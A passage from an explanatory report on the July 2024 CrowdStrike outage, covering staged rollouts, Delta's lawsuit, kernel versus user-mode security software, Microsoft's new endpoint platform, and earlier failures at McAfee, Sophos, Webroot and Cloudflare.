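A machine-hour here is one machine waiting one hour for the update. The smaller ring reduces crashes by a factor of ten but barely changes the delay, since nearly all the machines have to wait either way.

A very small ring can miss rare faults. Suppose a faulty file crashes only one machine in 10,000, perhaps because it conflicts with an unusual printer driver. A ring of 8,500 machines would have about a 43% chance of showing no crashes, while a ring of 85,000 would almost certainly show several. This is a reason to use a series of growing rings. The July fault, by contrast, crashed practically every machine that loaded the file, so even a few dozen machines would have revealed it.

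The stopping rule matters more than the size of the ring. On 19 July CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file. Suppose it had used a 0.1% ring but set the rollout to continue automatically after 30 minutes unless someone intervened. If staff had still taken 78 minutes, the file would have been available to the whole fleet for 48 minutes, and most of the machines would probably have crashed anyway. Staff might have reacted faster, since they can pause a rollout as soon as they notice that machines have gone silent and find the cause later. But a rollout that continues only after evidence that the updated machines are healthy would stop even if nobody was watching.

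Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on what the update does. Suppose, to favour speed, that every update blocks a technique that attackers are using successfully against ten of these 8.5 million machines each hour. A 30-minute pause then lets about five attacks through per update. Suppose also that one update in 40,000 would crash the whole fleet, which is roughly the record that Meyers's figures imply. The pause then prevents an average of about 210 machine crashes per update. On these numbers, it is worthwhile unless a successful attack does more than about 40 times as much harm as a crash.

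An attack can easily do that much harm, because an intruder on one machine may go on to encrypt a whole company's files. So the argument for speed is sound for some updates, and a vendor might reasonably shorten or skip the pause for a rule against a fast-moving attack. Pausing an update that only collects data lets through almost no attacks, so it does very little harm. The calculation can't determine the right length of pause, because the attack rate is invented and a single disaster is weak evidence for a failure rate. But the numbers would have to be very different to justify sending the July file to everyone at once.

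### How CrowdStrike releases content now

By 6 August 2024 CrowdStrike had added rings to its content distribution system. A new Template Instance must pass canary testing before CrowdStrike promotes it to successively wider rings. After each promotion, the company waits for a period it calls "bake-in time" while it collects data on crashes, false alarms and performance. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the instance.

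Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike now tries content on its own systems before releasing it to early adopters, and that this step would catch a repeat of the July fault. He is almost certainly right, because that fault would have crashed any Windows machine with a recent sensor. Faults that depend on a customer's unusual hardware or software are harder to catch internally, which is partly why the outer rings exist.

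CrowdStrike also let customers choose whether and when to receive content updates. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates* reported the first new controls in August 2024. At the hearing, Meyers said customers could receive content early, at general release or later, or decline it. He suggested early access for test machines and a longer wait for critical ones, but warned that customers who wait go without the latest protection. When a congressman asked whether CrowdStrike could override a customer's choice and force through an urgent update, Meyers said it could not.

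In July 2025 CrowdStrike announced that it had built a new Content Distribution System, which moves updates through the rings automatically. Customers can set separate schedules for test systems, office computers and critical infrastructure, and a dashboard shows them how far each release has progressed. They can also keep a group of machines on a particular version of the content until they choose to change it.

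CrowdStrike's technical documentation, *default_content_update_policy*, divides content into four categories. For each one, a customer can choose early access or general availability, and can delay general availability by 1 to 72 hours. Customers can pause updates in every category except "system critical", though they can pin that one. The "rapid response" category covers only lists of things to allow or block. That is narrower than what CrowdStrike called Rapid Response Content in 2024, so rules like those in channel file 291 presumably belong to a different category. CrowdStrike's *Content Update Policies*, a reference for programmers, also includes a command for reverting content.

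Delaying an update protects a customer only if other customers install it first and CrowdStrike notices when their machines fail. If every customer chose a 24-hour delay, a fault that the earlier rings had missed would reach all of them together a day later.

Frequent updates create another difficulty. Meyers said CrowdStrike would keep updating its product as often as it needed to. At 11 updates a day, a new one begins about every two hours. If each takes longer than that to pass through the rings, several will be in progress at once, and when a machine crashes it may be unclear which update to stop. CrowdStrike could group updates or withdraw all the recent ones, but neither the root-cause analysis nor the 2025 announcement explains what it does. They also give no ring sizes, pause lengths or stopping thresholds, so although the company has adopted the right kind of process, outsiders can't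 yet judge how much protection it gives.

### Microsoft's rule for security vendors

These changes applied to one company, but Microsoft has since made gradual release a condition of membership in the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), its partnership programme for companies that make security software for Windows. Microsoft gives members tools and technical resources. In return, they must meet the programme's requirements, sign a non-disclosure agreement and pass an independent test of their product each year.

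*The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the new condition, which belongs to version 3.0 of the programme. Security product updates "must be gradual, leverage deployment rings and leverage monitoring" to limit harm. Members must also test how they would respond to an incident. The wording makes no exception for configuration data, so it appears to cover files like the one CrowdStrike released in July 2024.

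Microsoft security executive David Weston told the trade publication CRN that gradual updates and rings help prevent "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. This is a reason to include varied machines in the first ring. A security company's own laptops may all be similar and recent, so a file that works on them could fail on a ten-year-old machine in a hospital.

CrowdStrike said in Microsoft's announcement that it had met all the new standards. Another vendor, WatchGuard, has published its procedures in *Microsoft AMDR* to demonstrate compliance. Microsoft's announcement sets no minimum ring size or minimum pause between rings, and it doesn't explain how Microsoft checks what members do. More detailed requirements may exist under the non-disclosure agreement. Under the public wording alone, a vendor might comply while leaving only minutes between rings, which would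 be too short if its staff needed an hour to notice a problem.

The rule also applies only within Microsoft's programme. It does not bind companies such as Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure and had outages in 2025 after sending faulty configuration across its own network.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta's suit accuses CrowdStrike of computer trespass as well as gross negligence over the missing test. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, Delta claims that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised back door in the airline's computers and forced the update through. The trespass claim depends partly on the difference between the two release paths, because customers could control the sensor version but not the content that followed.

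CrowdStrike acknowledges that the update was flawed but denies that it is liable in this way. It argues that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, and that Georgia law does not let Delta bring these claims as torts, meaning civil wrongs separate from a breach of contract (ch-aviation, an aviation news service, summarises both arguments). It also blames Delta for the length of the disruption, saying the airline refused its help and had flawed computer systems.

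On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia allowed Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. She also allowed a narrower version of its fraud claim, that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to introduce an unauthorised back door. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reports that she based her negligence ruling on Delta's specific allegation about testing on one computer, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong".

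Reuters reported that the ruling let Delta pursue "much of its lawsuit", while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the claims that were dismissed, including some of the fraud allegations, product liability and deceptive business practices. Reuters' description seems fairer on conduct, since the claims about testing and forced delivery both survived. But surviving a motion to dismiss is a low bar, and the judge called the standards "indulgent".

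The amount at stake is also uncertain. Delta puts its net loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the court either to reject the case or to limit damages to a few million dollars, according to the Australian broadcaster 2LT. The outcome may depend on whether the negligence was "gross", because courts are often unwilling to let a contract limit liability for very serious carelessness. CrowdStrike can cite its validator and stress test as evidence that it took some care, but Delta can reply that neither involved running the new file on a Windows machine.

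The ruling let the case move towards discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents. Those documents could show whether anyone at CrowdStrike had proposed releasing content updates in stages before July 2024, and why the company had not done so.

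## Why could one fault disable a whole machine?

A staged rollout would have spared most of the machines that crashed on 19 July, but each machine that received the file would still have stopped completely. The sensor made its invalid read in the kernel, where Windows cannot close the faulty program and keep running. Most machines crashed again after a restart.

### What kernel mode offers a security product

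Most makers of Windows security software, including Microsoft, run part of their product in the kernel, mainly because code there can observe and stop things as they happen. A kernel driver can register for callbacks, which are calls Windows makes to the driver whenever a certain event occurs, such as a program starting. It can also register as a file-system filter, which puts it between programs and the disk. Every request to open, change or delete a file then passes through the driver, which can refuse it.

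Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on the internal design of Windows, told the trade publication Channel Dive that a kernel driver can examine a new process and end it before it does anything. Software in user mode has traditionally been notified only after the process starts running, by which time a short-lived malicious program may have finished its work.

Kernel drivers can also start early. Some malicious programs, known as bootkits and rootkits, load before ordinary software and can then hide from it. After the outage, CrowdStrike defended its design by arguing that a sensor that starts too late may depend on parts of Windows that an attacker has already altered.

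Running in the kernel also makes a security product harder to tamper with. Attackers who break into a company often gain administrator rights, and an administrator can stop most user-mode programs. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, told Channel Dive that a user-mode security product runs at the same level as the malware it is trying to stop, so each has the same opportunity to disable the other. Ransomware gangs already use tools called "EDR killers" to disable security products. EDR, or endpoint detection and response, is the industry's name for products like Falcon.

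Kernel code is also faster. Passing each event to a user-mode program and waiting for an answer takes time, and a busy server may handle thousands of file operations a second. CrowdStrike gives an example where the program might never answer. Ransomware can encrypt a file by changing the copy in memory and leaving Windows to write the changes to disk later. A user-mode program is badly placed to approve those writes, because Windows may have moved some of the program's own memory to disk. Windows would then have to read that memory back before the program could answer, but it could be waiting for the answer before using the disk.

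The trade-off for these advantages is that Windows cannot contain a driver failure, because drivers share the kernel's memory. After a serious driver error, Windows cannot determine what else the driver has damaged, and it stops the machine partly to avoid saving corrupted data.

### Falcon's drivers

Microsoft wrote that CrowdStrike loads four driver modules, but the crash dump Microsoft published names five. The extra module is probably the boot driver, which Windows had unloaded before the crash.

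| Driver | When Windows starts it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CSBoot | In the early-launch group, before other companies' drivers | Guards the start-up process |
| CSFirmwareAnalysis | With the first drivers | Examines firmware, the software built into the hardware |
| csagent | Slightly later in start-up, before anyone can log in | Monitors files and named pipes and receives content updates; crashed on 19 July |
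| CSDeviceControl | When needed | Controls attached devices |
| cspcm4 | Start setting not published | Purpose not published |

CSBoot uses a Windows feature called Early Launch Antimalware (ELAM), which starts an approved security driver before other vendors' drivers. The ELAM driver can classify each later driver as good, bad or unknown, and Windows uses that classification to decide whether to load the driver. Vendors needed an ELAM driver even to protect their user-mode software. Sophos, a competitor of CrowdStrike, explains that Windows runs a vendor's tamper-resistant processes only if the vendor supplies an ELAM driver, and that only those processes may register as the machine's antivirus. A serious Windows antivirus product therefore had to run at least some code in the kernel.

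Microsoft's dump also shows that csagent had the ordinary error setting, under which Windows logs a problem and carries on if a driver fails to load. That setting did not help on 19 July because csagent loaded normally and failed later, while running.

### Certified code and uncertified data

CrowdStrike's drivers had passed the tests of Windows Hardware Quality Labs (WHQL), Microsoft's certification programme. Microsoft says these tests include fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of odd or malformed input), automated analysis of the code, and checks while the driver runs. Windows also has a safeguard called memory integrity, which allows code to run in the kernel only after it passes a check and prevents anyone from altering it afterwards.

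The July crash broke none of these rules, because the code that failed was certified and the channel file supplied only data.

CrowdStrike stresses that its driver contains no interpreter "capable of general-purpose compute" and that channel files provide only inputs to rules already fixed in the code. This restriction is worthwhile because someone who tampered with a channel file could not use it to run their own program in the kernel. But it doesn't ensure that the fixed code can handle every input safely.

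New content arrived several times a day, so customers were nearly always running a combination of code and data that Microsoft had never tested. CrowdStrike's sensor switches off some of its functions when it runs on a version of the Windows kernel that CrowdStrike has not fully tested, but it had no equivalent precaution for new content.

Certification may be a weak guarantee even for code. *Windows resiliency* (Cable, 2024) set out Microsoft's advice to customers six days after the outage. In a comment below it, a reader named Olli Janatuinen said he had published a Windows-certified driver designed to cause a blue screen. He doesn't say which kind of certification it had. CrowdStrike points out that Microsoft also offers attestation signing, which requires much less testing than WHQL, so his driver may have been signed that way.

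### Why the machines kept crashing

Restarting a computer fixes many faults by clearing the memory, but it didn't fix this one because the channel file was on the disk. The main driver loaded during start-up and read the same file, and the machine crashed again when Windows programs began to use named pipes.

CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file at 05:27 UTC, but a crashed machine had to stay up long enough to connect to the internet and download the good version. *Microsoft changes Windows in attempt to prevent next CrowdStrike-style catastrophe* explains that many machines could not do this because the faulty update loaded so early during start-up.

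Some machines recovered after a restart because they connected to the network and downloaded the corrected file before they could crash again. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart affected machines, preferably on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. Microsoft said some customers with virtual machines on its Azure cloud had needed as many as 15 restarts. If each restart had a one-in-ten chance of success, independent of the others, 15 restarts would recover about 79% of machines. In practice the chances were probably not independent, since a computer that was slow to connect once would usually be slow again.

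The remote-management tools that companies use to repair computers were mostly useless because they start after the kernel drivers and need a working Windows. Technicians usually had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only a basic set of drivers and leaves out Falcon's main one, then delete the files whose names began with "C-00000291" from the CrowdStrike folder and restart normally.

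The repair was simple, and a practised technician could finish a machine in minutes, but someone usually had to be at the keyboard. If each repair took 15 minutes, an organisation with 1,000 crashed computers faced 250 hours of work, plus the time to reach departure boards, shop tills and branch offices.

Encryption slowed many repairs further. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, usually unlocks the disk automatically when the computer starts normally. If someone starts the computer another way, BitLocker may require a 48-digit recovery key, because a thief trying to read the disk would do something similar. Companies keep these keys centrally, and some kept them on Windows servers that had also crashed, so they had to repair those servers first.

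Microsoft had over 5,000 support engineers working around the clock and released a recovery tool that technicians could run from a USB stick. One version of the tool started the computer from the stick and deleted the faulty file, but sometimes needed the BitLocker key. The other used safe mode, which could avoid the need for the key but required an administrator's password. The tool saved typing and reduced mistakes, but someone still had to carry the stick from machine to machine.

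Cable reports that virtual and cloud machines were among the quickest to recover, and that organisations with recent restore points also did better. A virtual machine's disk is a file on another computer, so an administrator can work remotely, either restoring an earlier copy or attaching the disk to a healthy machine and deleting the bad file.

A simple safeguard in the sensor could have prevented much of this labour. Before using a new channel file, the sensor could have recorded on disk that the file was on its first trial, then cleared the record after a few minutes of normal running. If the machine restarted with the record still in place, the sensor could have gone back to the previous file. Every affected machine would still have crashed once, but most would then have recovered by themselves. The safeguard would also let an attacker who could crash the machine at the right moment make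 the sensor drop a new rule, though someone with that much control could already do more damage in other ways.

### Quick Machine Recovery

In November 2024, Microsoft announced Quick Machine Recovery, a way to send fixes to PCs that cannot start, "without needing physical access to the PC" (Microsoft). It relies on the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system that opens after several failed starts. This system doesn't load the faulty driver, so it can stay running long enough to reach the network.

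Microsoft describes a process in which it detects that many machines are failing to start, prepares a fix and publishes it through Windows Update. Each affected machine, running in its recovery environment, then downloads the fix, applies it and restarts. With this process, the fix on 19 July would have been to delete one file. The delay would have depended mainly on how fast Microsoft could identify the cause and check the fix, and technicians would not have had to visit machines that could get online.

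The feature reached Windows 11 in the summer of 2025, but its default settings leave out many of the machines that mattered most in 2024. At release it was on by default for home users and off for businesses unless an administrator enabled it. In March 2026 Microsoft began turning it on automatically for Professional edition computers that no organisation manages. It stays off by default on managed computers, which in 2024 included the typical computer in a hospital or an airport. One reason to leave it off is that many administrators don't want an outside company changing their machines without permission. But administrators who haven't enabled it before an outage can't easily do so on a machine that no longer starts. The original release also covered only Windows 11, not the Windows servers that other computers depend on.

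### Should security software be in the kernel?

Quick Machine Recovery shortens an outage but doesn't prevent the crash. The July 2024 outage revived a long-running argument over whether security products should have so much code in the kernel.

In its technical account of the crash, Microsoft accepted the advantages of kernel drivers but said that they come "at the cost of resilience". It recommended that vendors keep only a minimal sensor in the kernel, to collect data and carry out blocking, and do everything else in user mode, including managing updates and parsing content (reading a file and working out what it contains). The CrowdStrike sensor failed while doing this kind of parsing. Microsoft had also moved its own code for reading fonts, which are likewise complicated files that arrive from outside, out of the kernel.

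CrowdStrike replied that it already uses user mode where it considers this safe. Since 2017, for example, it has run its machine-learning antivirus engine in a restricted user-mode process. It said it keeps more code in the kernel partly because some customers still run Windows 7 and Server 2008 R2, which lack the newer user-mode features, and it ships one kernel-level sensor for all versions. It also argued that moving code to user mode doesn't automatically make a product reliable, because some faults in privileged user-mode services can crash the machine too.

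These are good arguments for having a driver, but weaker ones for having it interpret new rules, as it did on 19 July. Starting early and resisting tampering require some code in the kernel, but that code doesn't have to interpret new rules. Speed is a better reason, because a rule that blocks an action has to be evaluated before the action completes. But the July update was meant to gather data, so the driver could have recorded the named-pipe activity and passed it to a user-mode process to compare with the new rules a moment later. CrowdStrike may have found it simpler to use one interpreter for every kind of rule. That is a normal engineering choice, but it exposed the whole machine to faults in rules that didn't need kernel speed.

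Yosifovich told Channel Dive that it is "almost impossible" for security products to leave the kernel completely without major re-engineering or becoming less powerful. Microsoft's recommendation didn't require them to leave completely, so the two positions are closer than the public argument suggested.

### The 2009 undertaking

Critics asked why Microsoft had let other companies' software run in the Windows kernel when Apple had been closing its own kernel to them. A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal after the outage that an agreement with the European Commission legally prevented the company from doing the same. In 2009, to settle a competition complaint, Microsoft had agreed to give makers of security software the same access to Windows that its own security products use.

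The undertaking requires Microsoft to treat rival security products and its own equally. It doesn't require security products to run in the kernel, so Microsoft could in principle have moved them all out, including its own Defender. It could not have excluded rivals from the kernel while Defender stayed there. The Commission responded that Microsoft was free to adapt its security arrangements within competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised security concerns about the matter with the Commission.

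Microsoft's explanation is therefore incomplete, though the undertaking made change harder. To comply, Microsoft had to build user-mode tools good enough for its competitors and then use the same tools itself, a much larger job than closing the kernel. Apple made a comparable change without this obligation and with far fewer old business systems to support.

### The user-mode route on macOS

In 2019 Apple began to phase out other companies' kernel extensions and introduced the Endpoint Security framework, which lets approved security products monitor activity on a Mac from user mode. CrowdStrike's Mac sensor uses the framework.

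A security product can request two kinds of message from macOS. One reports that something has happened. The other reports that something is about to happen, such as a program starting, and macOS holds the action until the product allows or denies it. If the product doesn't respond before a deadline, macOS ends its process. A fault that crashed or froze the product would therefore usually leave the Mac running.

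The problem Yosifovich described, of being notified about a process too late, comes from the tools an operating system offers, not from user mode itself. A user-mode program can also block an action in advance if the kernel waits for its response. Waiting takes time, so the concern about speed is harder to remove than the concern about late notification.

The Macs' escape in July 2024 is not evidence for this design, though, because CrowdStrike sent the faulty file only to Windows sensors.

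### Checking programs before they run on Linux

Linux offers a different compromise, called eBPF (originally "extended Berkeley Packet Filter"). It lets a company run small programs inside the kernel, but only after a part of the kernel called the verifier has checked them. CrowdStrike uses eBPF in its Linux sensor.

The verifier works through the paths a program could take, tracking the possible values of each variable, and rejects the program if any path could read memory out of bounds or fail to finish. Suppose an eBPF program had a fault like the one in July. It has an array of 20 eight-byte entries, 160 bytes in all, and reads whichever entry a settings file specifies. The verifier must allow for any number in the file, so it rejects the program. If the programmer adds a test that stops when the number is above 19, the verifier can calculate that the last possible read begins at byte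 152 and ends at byte 160. The program is now safe with any settings file, so the verifier accepts it.

This is a stronger guarantee than testing gives. CrowdStrike's tests covered the rules its staff had thought to try. A verifier would have rejected the code when the company first released it in February, without needing the July file. The guarantee comes with tight limits on what the programs can do, so security companies still have to put their more complicated analysis in user mode.

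It also depends on the verifier and the rest of the kernel having no bugs. In June 2024, the Linux company Red Hat warned that machines with one version of its kernel could crash after starting up if the Falcon sensor was using eBPF. Even a badly written program should be unable to crash the kernel once it has passed the verifier, so a failure like this points to a bug in the kernel's own code, and the crash was fixed by correcting the kernel.

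Another customer wrote on the forum Hacker News that a Falcon update in April 2024 had crashed all its servers running Debian, another version of Linux, and that they would not restart. This is weaker evidence about eBPF, because Falcon could also run on Linux through an ordinary kernel module, which no verifier checks, and it is unclear from the post which kind of sensor the servers used. The account does suggest that the weakness of the July release was not limited to Windows.

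### Microsoft's user-mode platform

Microsoft began work on a user-mode system for Windows after meeting with security vendors in September 2024, and gave a group of them a private preview in July 2025. The vendors had to list every function of their products that used the kernel, including some in decades-old code, while Microsoft was still designing the replacement. Channel Dive reported during this work that customers might wait years for results. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told the publication that there would always be some awkward feature left to move, and that products would likely end up running partly in the kernel and partly in user mode.

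On 17 November 2026 Microsoft made the Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), security products can use it from user mode to monitor files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks the resources that programs use). They can also block activity, which was previously difficult from user mode. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, Windows has "recovery mechanisms designed to restore the system". Microsoft hasn't explained in detail how these work, but they are aimed at the kind of loop that trapped machines in July 2024.

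Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use the platform before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike has scheduled Falcon for the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft also expects to preview Defender. Four other vendors plan to follow in the first half of that year. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, calls the change a partial transition and writes that Microsoft involved the vendors in the design so that nobody could accuse it of favouring Defender.

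At CrowdStrike's annual conference in September 2026, Alex Ionescu, the company's chief technology innovation officer, described plans for a sensor that depends less on kernel code. In *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, an industry analyst's report on the conference, Montenegro (2026) calls the redesign promising but notes that much of the work to split the sensor into separate modules was still in private preview. In Microsoft's November announcement, Ionescu said that the new platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon's customers already have, which suggests that Falcon will keep kernel drivers for now. The first products were forecast to take years, and the platform was released sooner than that, but a complete move out of the kernel may still take years, if it happens at all.

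Microsoft's new platform also has a kernel driver. In *WESP*, an analysis of the software, the independent researcher DbgMan (2026) found that the driver reports kernel events and compares them with rules that security vendors upload. The rules can block a new process, a registry change or an attempt to use a file. The events include the use of named pipes, so a vendor could probably write rules like CrowdStrike's July ones for the new platform. A vendor's data would then still direct code in the kernel, as it did on 19 July.

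The arrangement is still safer in several respects. A user-mode component translates the vendor's rules into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart of yes-or-no tests, so a malformed rule may fail before it reaches the kernel. Microsoft wrote the driver in Rust, a programming language that normally checks the bounds of an array before reading from it. A failed check prevents the code from reading neighbouring memory, but if the programmer hasn't handled the failure, it can still halt the program, and in the kernel that could halt the machine.

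One shared driver has also replaced many separate ones. Microsoft can test it more thoroughly than dozens of vendors can test their own. But a serious fault in it could affect the customers of several security companies at once, whereas the CrowdStrike fault affected only CrowdStrike's.

### What leaving the kernel would have changed

If the Content Interpreter had been running in a user-mode process in July 2024, with the same missing value and the same release to every machine, the invalid read would have crashed that process and Windows would have kept running. Airlines could have kept checking in passengers and hospitals could have opened their records. Anscombe similarly says in Channel Dive that the severity "would have probably been very different".

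Repair would also have been easier. Windows would probably have restarted the failed process, which would have read the file and crashed again, but this loop would have been confined to the sensor. The machine would have been online, and if CrowdStrike had kept its updating software in a separate process, each sensor could have downloaded the good file soon after 05:27 UTC and recovered without help.

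Until then, however, some 8.5 million machines would have lost at least part of their protection at the same time. CrowdStrike says in its own defence that a lapse in a user-mode service leaves "protection and visibility gaps". A small driver might have kept enforcing older rules. Windows turns Defender off when another product registers as the antivirus, so Defender could have served as a backup only if something had turned it back on.

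This failure would have been less visible than a blue screen and in one way more dangerous, because an unprotected computer that is still running and exchanging data is easier to break into than a crashed one. An attacker who noticed the gap in protection would have had over an hour to use it. Most organisations would still have been much better off than with a crash, because the gap would have been short and few attackers would have been ready for it. A staged rollout would have reduced the danger further by limiting how many machines were unprotected at once, which moving code out of the kernel does not do.

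It also does not prevent a product from doing harm while working as designed. Security software must be able to block programs and files, and a rule that wrongly blocks something Windows needs can make a machine unusable without any invalid read or crash. Microsoft's new platform lets user-mode software do this blocking, which is presumably why the platform's start-up recovery covers bad rules as well as faulty products.

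## Has security software failed this way before and since?

Well before July 2024, antivirus products had disabled computers by blocking files that Windows needs. One of the worst cases occurred at McAfee in 2010, when its chief technology officer was George Kurtz, later the chief executive of CrowdStrike. If the July 2024 outage is an archetype, meaning a typical example of how security software fails at scale, other failures should share its main features:

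- Data, not new program code, set off the fault.
- The data reached the whole fleet quickly.
- The software held a privileged position, so other things stopped working when it failed.
- A hidden bug had survived earlier successes.
- Repair was slow, even after the company had withdrawn the data.

Security software sometimes crashes and takes down its host computer, as Falcon did. At other times it keeps running but mistakes something harmless for a threat and uses its normal powers against it.

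### McAfee in April 2010

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released version 5958 of its virus definitions. An antivirus program compares the files on a computer with these definitions and quarantines any that match, moving them somewhere they cannot run. McAfee wrote one of the new definitions to catch W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files. On Windows XP Service Pack 3, that definition also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate part of Windows that many programs depend on. There was good reason to look for a virus there, because malware often hides inside svchost, as Krebs on Security (2010) noted that day.

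Computers that lost svchost restarted repeatedly and dropped off the network. Many companies distributed definitions with a McAfee management tool. Bruneau (2010) wrote in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that the tool apparently helped the bad update spread faster but could not reverse it, because the damaged machines were offline. Technicians usually had to start each computer in safe mode, install a correction and sometimes copy svchost back by hand. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* relays an estimate of 30 minutes' labour per machine. Prince (2010) reported in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries.

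McAfee's spokesman first said that the definition had passed quality testing. A day later the company blamed a recent change to its test environment, according to *McAfee* (2010), a report by the news agency AFP. Jason (2010), in *Follow-up*, gives a fuller account from a McAfee engineer. The engineer told Jason that a colleague of about 15 years had altered the test environment to match a defence customer's computers and that nobody had changed it back, which hid the conflict with Windows XP Service Pack 3. This account is second-hand, but it fits McAfee's public statement.

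The number of affected computers is uncertain. McAfee counted customers rather than computers, and said that the update affected less than half of one per cent of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum mentions guesses as high as 300,000 computers, and SC Magazine's *McAfee error wreaks havoc on corporate systems* cites reports of hundreds of thousands or possibly millions. At 30 minutes each, 300,000 repairs would take 150,000 hours. The total might have been much larger if the fault had not required a scanning option that, according to McAfee, was off by default.

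It is also unclear how quickly McAfee stopped the release. David DeWalt, then its chief executive, said eight years later that the file had "wiped out every computer in 1,672 companies in 16 minutes" before an engineer withdrew it, according to Cyber Defense Magazine's *CDM Exclusive Future of Cybersecurity Whitepaper with Dr. David G. DeWalt* (2018). But administrators writing on the day described losing only some of their machines. The engineer whom Jason heard said McAfee had lacked a quick way to withdraw a definition file because it copied each one to many servers.

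Some customers had their own protection. One reader told the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet security problems, that their organisation had avoided the failure by testing each definition file on a small pilot group before releasing it more widely. Jason also listed delaying every update as an option, but asked, "What happens if everybody delays?"

Kurtz's presence at both companies drew a lot of comment in 2024. *CrowdStrike CSO blasts own failure as stock plummets* (Hetzner, 2024) pointed out that he should have had some practice handling such a crisis. None of these accounts connects him with the faulty definition or the altered test environment, so the coincidence does little to explain either failure.

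The McAfee failure had four of the five features. It lacked the hidden bug, because the antivirus program correctly applied a faulty definition.

### Sophos and Webroot

On 19 September 2012 an analyst at Sophos wrote a faulty detection rule that classed many updating programs, including Sophos's own, as malware. The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* (2012) reports that the fix was hard to install because many computers could no longer update themselves. Sophos released the correction at 18:48 UTC the same day, according to a company notice that a reader posted to the SANS Internet Storm Center.

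Sophos had a 12-step test procedure that should have caught the rule. In its post-incident report, quoted in *Sophos blames human error for anti-virus bug* (Hutchinson, 2012), the company blamed a mistake in code review, a misreading of test results and "a mismatch in test environments". It also corrected a side effect in its detection engine that had contributed to the error, so a hidden weakness in the code may have played some part.

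Sophos said customers with the default settings were less badly affected. The damage lasted where the product deleted files instead of quarantining them. One administrator said it had removed the updaters for Adobe Flash, Java and Dell software from hundreds of PCs. Those machines still worked but would no longer receive security fixes automatically. Softpedia reported in *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst Other Factors* that Sophos planned to replace its "Delete" option with a quarantine from which customers could recover files. There seems to be no worldwide count of affected machines. Tullett (2012) reported in *Sophos false positive causes chaos* that the head of Sophos's South African partner estimated that 35% of users there had been affected.

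Webroot, another antivirus company, made a similar mistake on 24 April 2017. It wrongly classified as bad a folder that malware often targets, according to its *Critical Service Announcement*. Its product then quarantined legitimate applications and, as TechTarget reported, some Windows system files.

The rule was live for only 13 minutes, a sixth of the time that CrowdStrike's file was available. But correcting it in Webroot's cloud did not restore the files that customers' machines had already quarantined. Webroot (2017) offered a manual fix the same day and a repair tool two days later. It warned customers not to uninstall the product in the meantime, because that would make the files unrecoverable. Four days after the error, Webroot still had about 80 open support requests about the tool.

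Data had also made antivirus software malfunction long before 2024. In the mid-2000s, Trend Micro released a virus definition file that overloaded processors and locked up many customers' machines, according to CRN's *McAfee Releases Flawed Patch*. eWeek's *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos* traces the worst of the problem to one pattern in the file, which could use all of a processor's capacity. This is the early antivirus case most like July 2024, because the harm came from the program's attempt to process the data, not from misclassifying a file.

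### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors. Each request passes through a program called a proxy, which filters out attacks and forwards the rest. One part of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot, meaning an automated program. A "feature file" lists the characteristics the model uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

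In its post-mortem of the outage on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions. After the change, the query that built the feature file returned duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy had set aside memory for 200. The new file exceeded 200. (Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, which doesn't match a rise from 60 to more than 200.)

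The company was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the same file caused a different failure in each. The new proxy, written in Rust, checked the number of features, found too many, and crashed because it had no code to handle that result. Visitors received error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set it to block bots blocked large numbers of real visitors.

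An automated test detected trouble at 11:31 UTC, within minutes of the first errors, but engineers took about two more hours to identify the file as the cause. They first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, so each new file might be good or bad depending on which part of the database had built it. Each file then went to the whole network at once. At 14:30 engineers sent out an older file and restarted the proxies. Most traffic then returned to normal, and the last services recovered by 17:06.

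The second outage came on 5 December 2025, while Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To detect attacks, its firewall had to examine more of each request, so engineers began using the company's gradual deployment system to raise the limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal testing tool did not support the larger limit, and nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off through a different system, which reaches every server within seconds.

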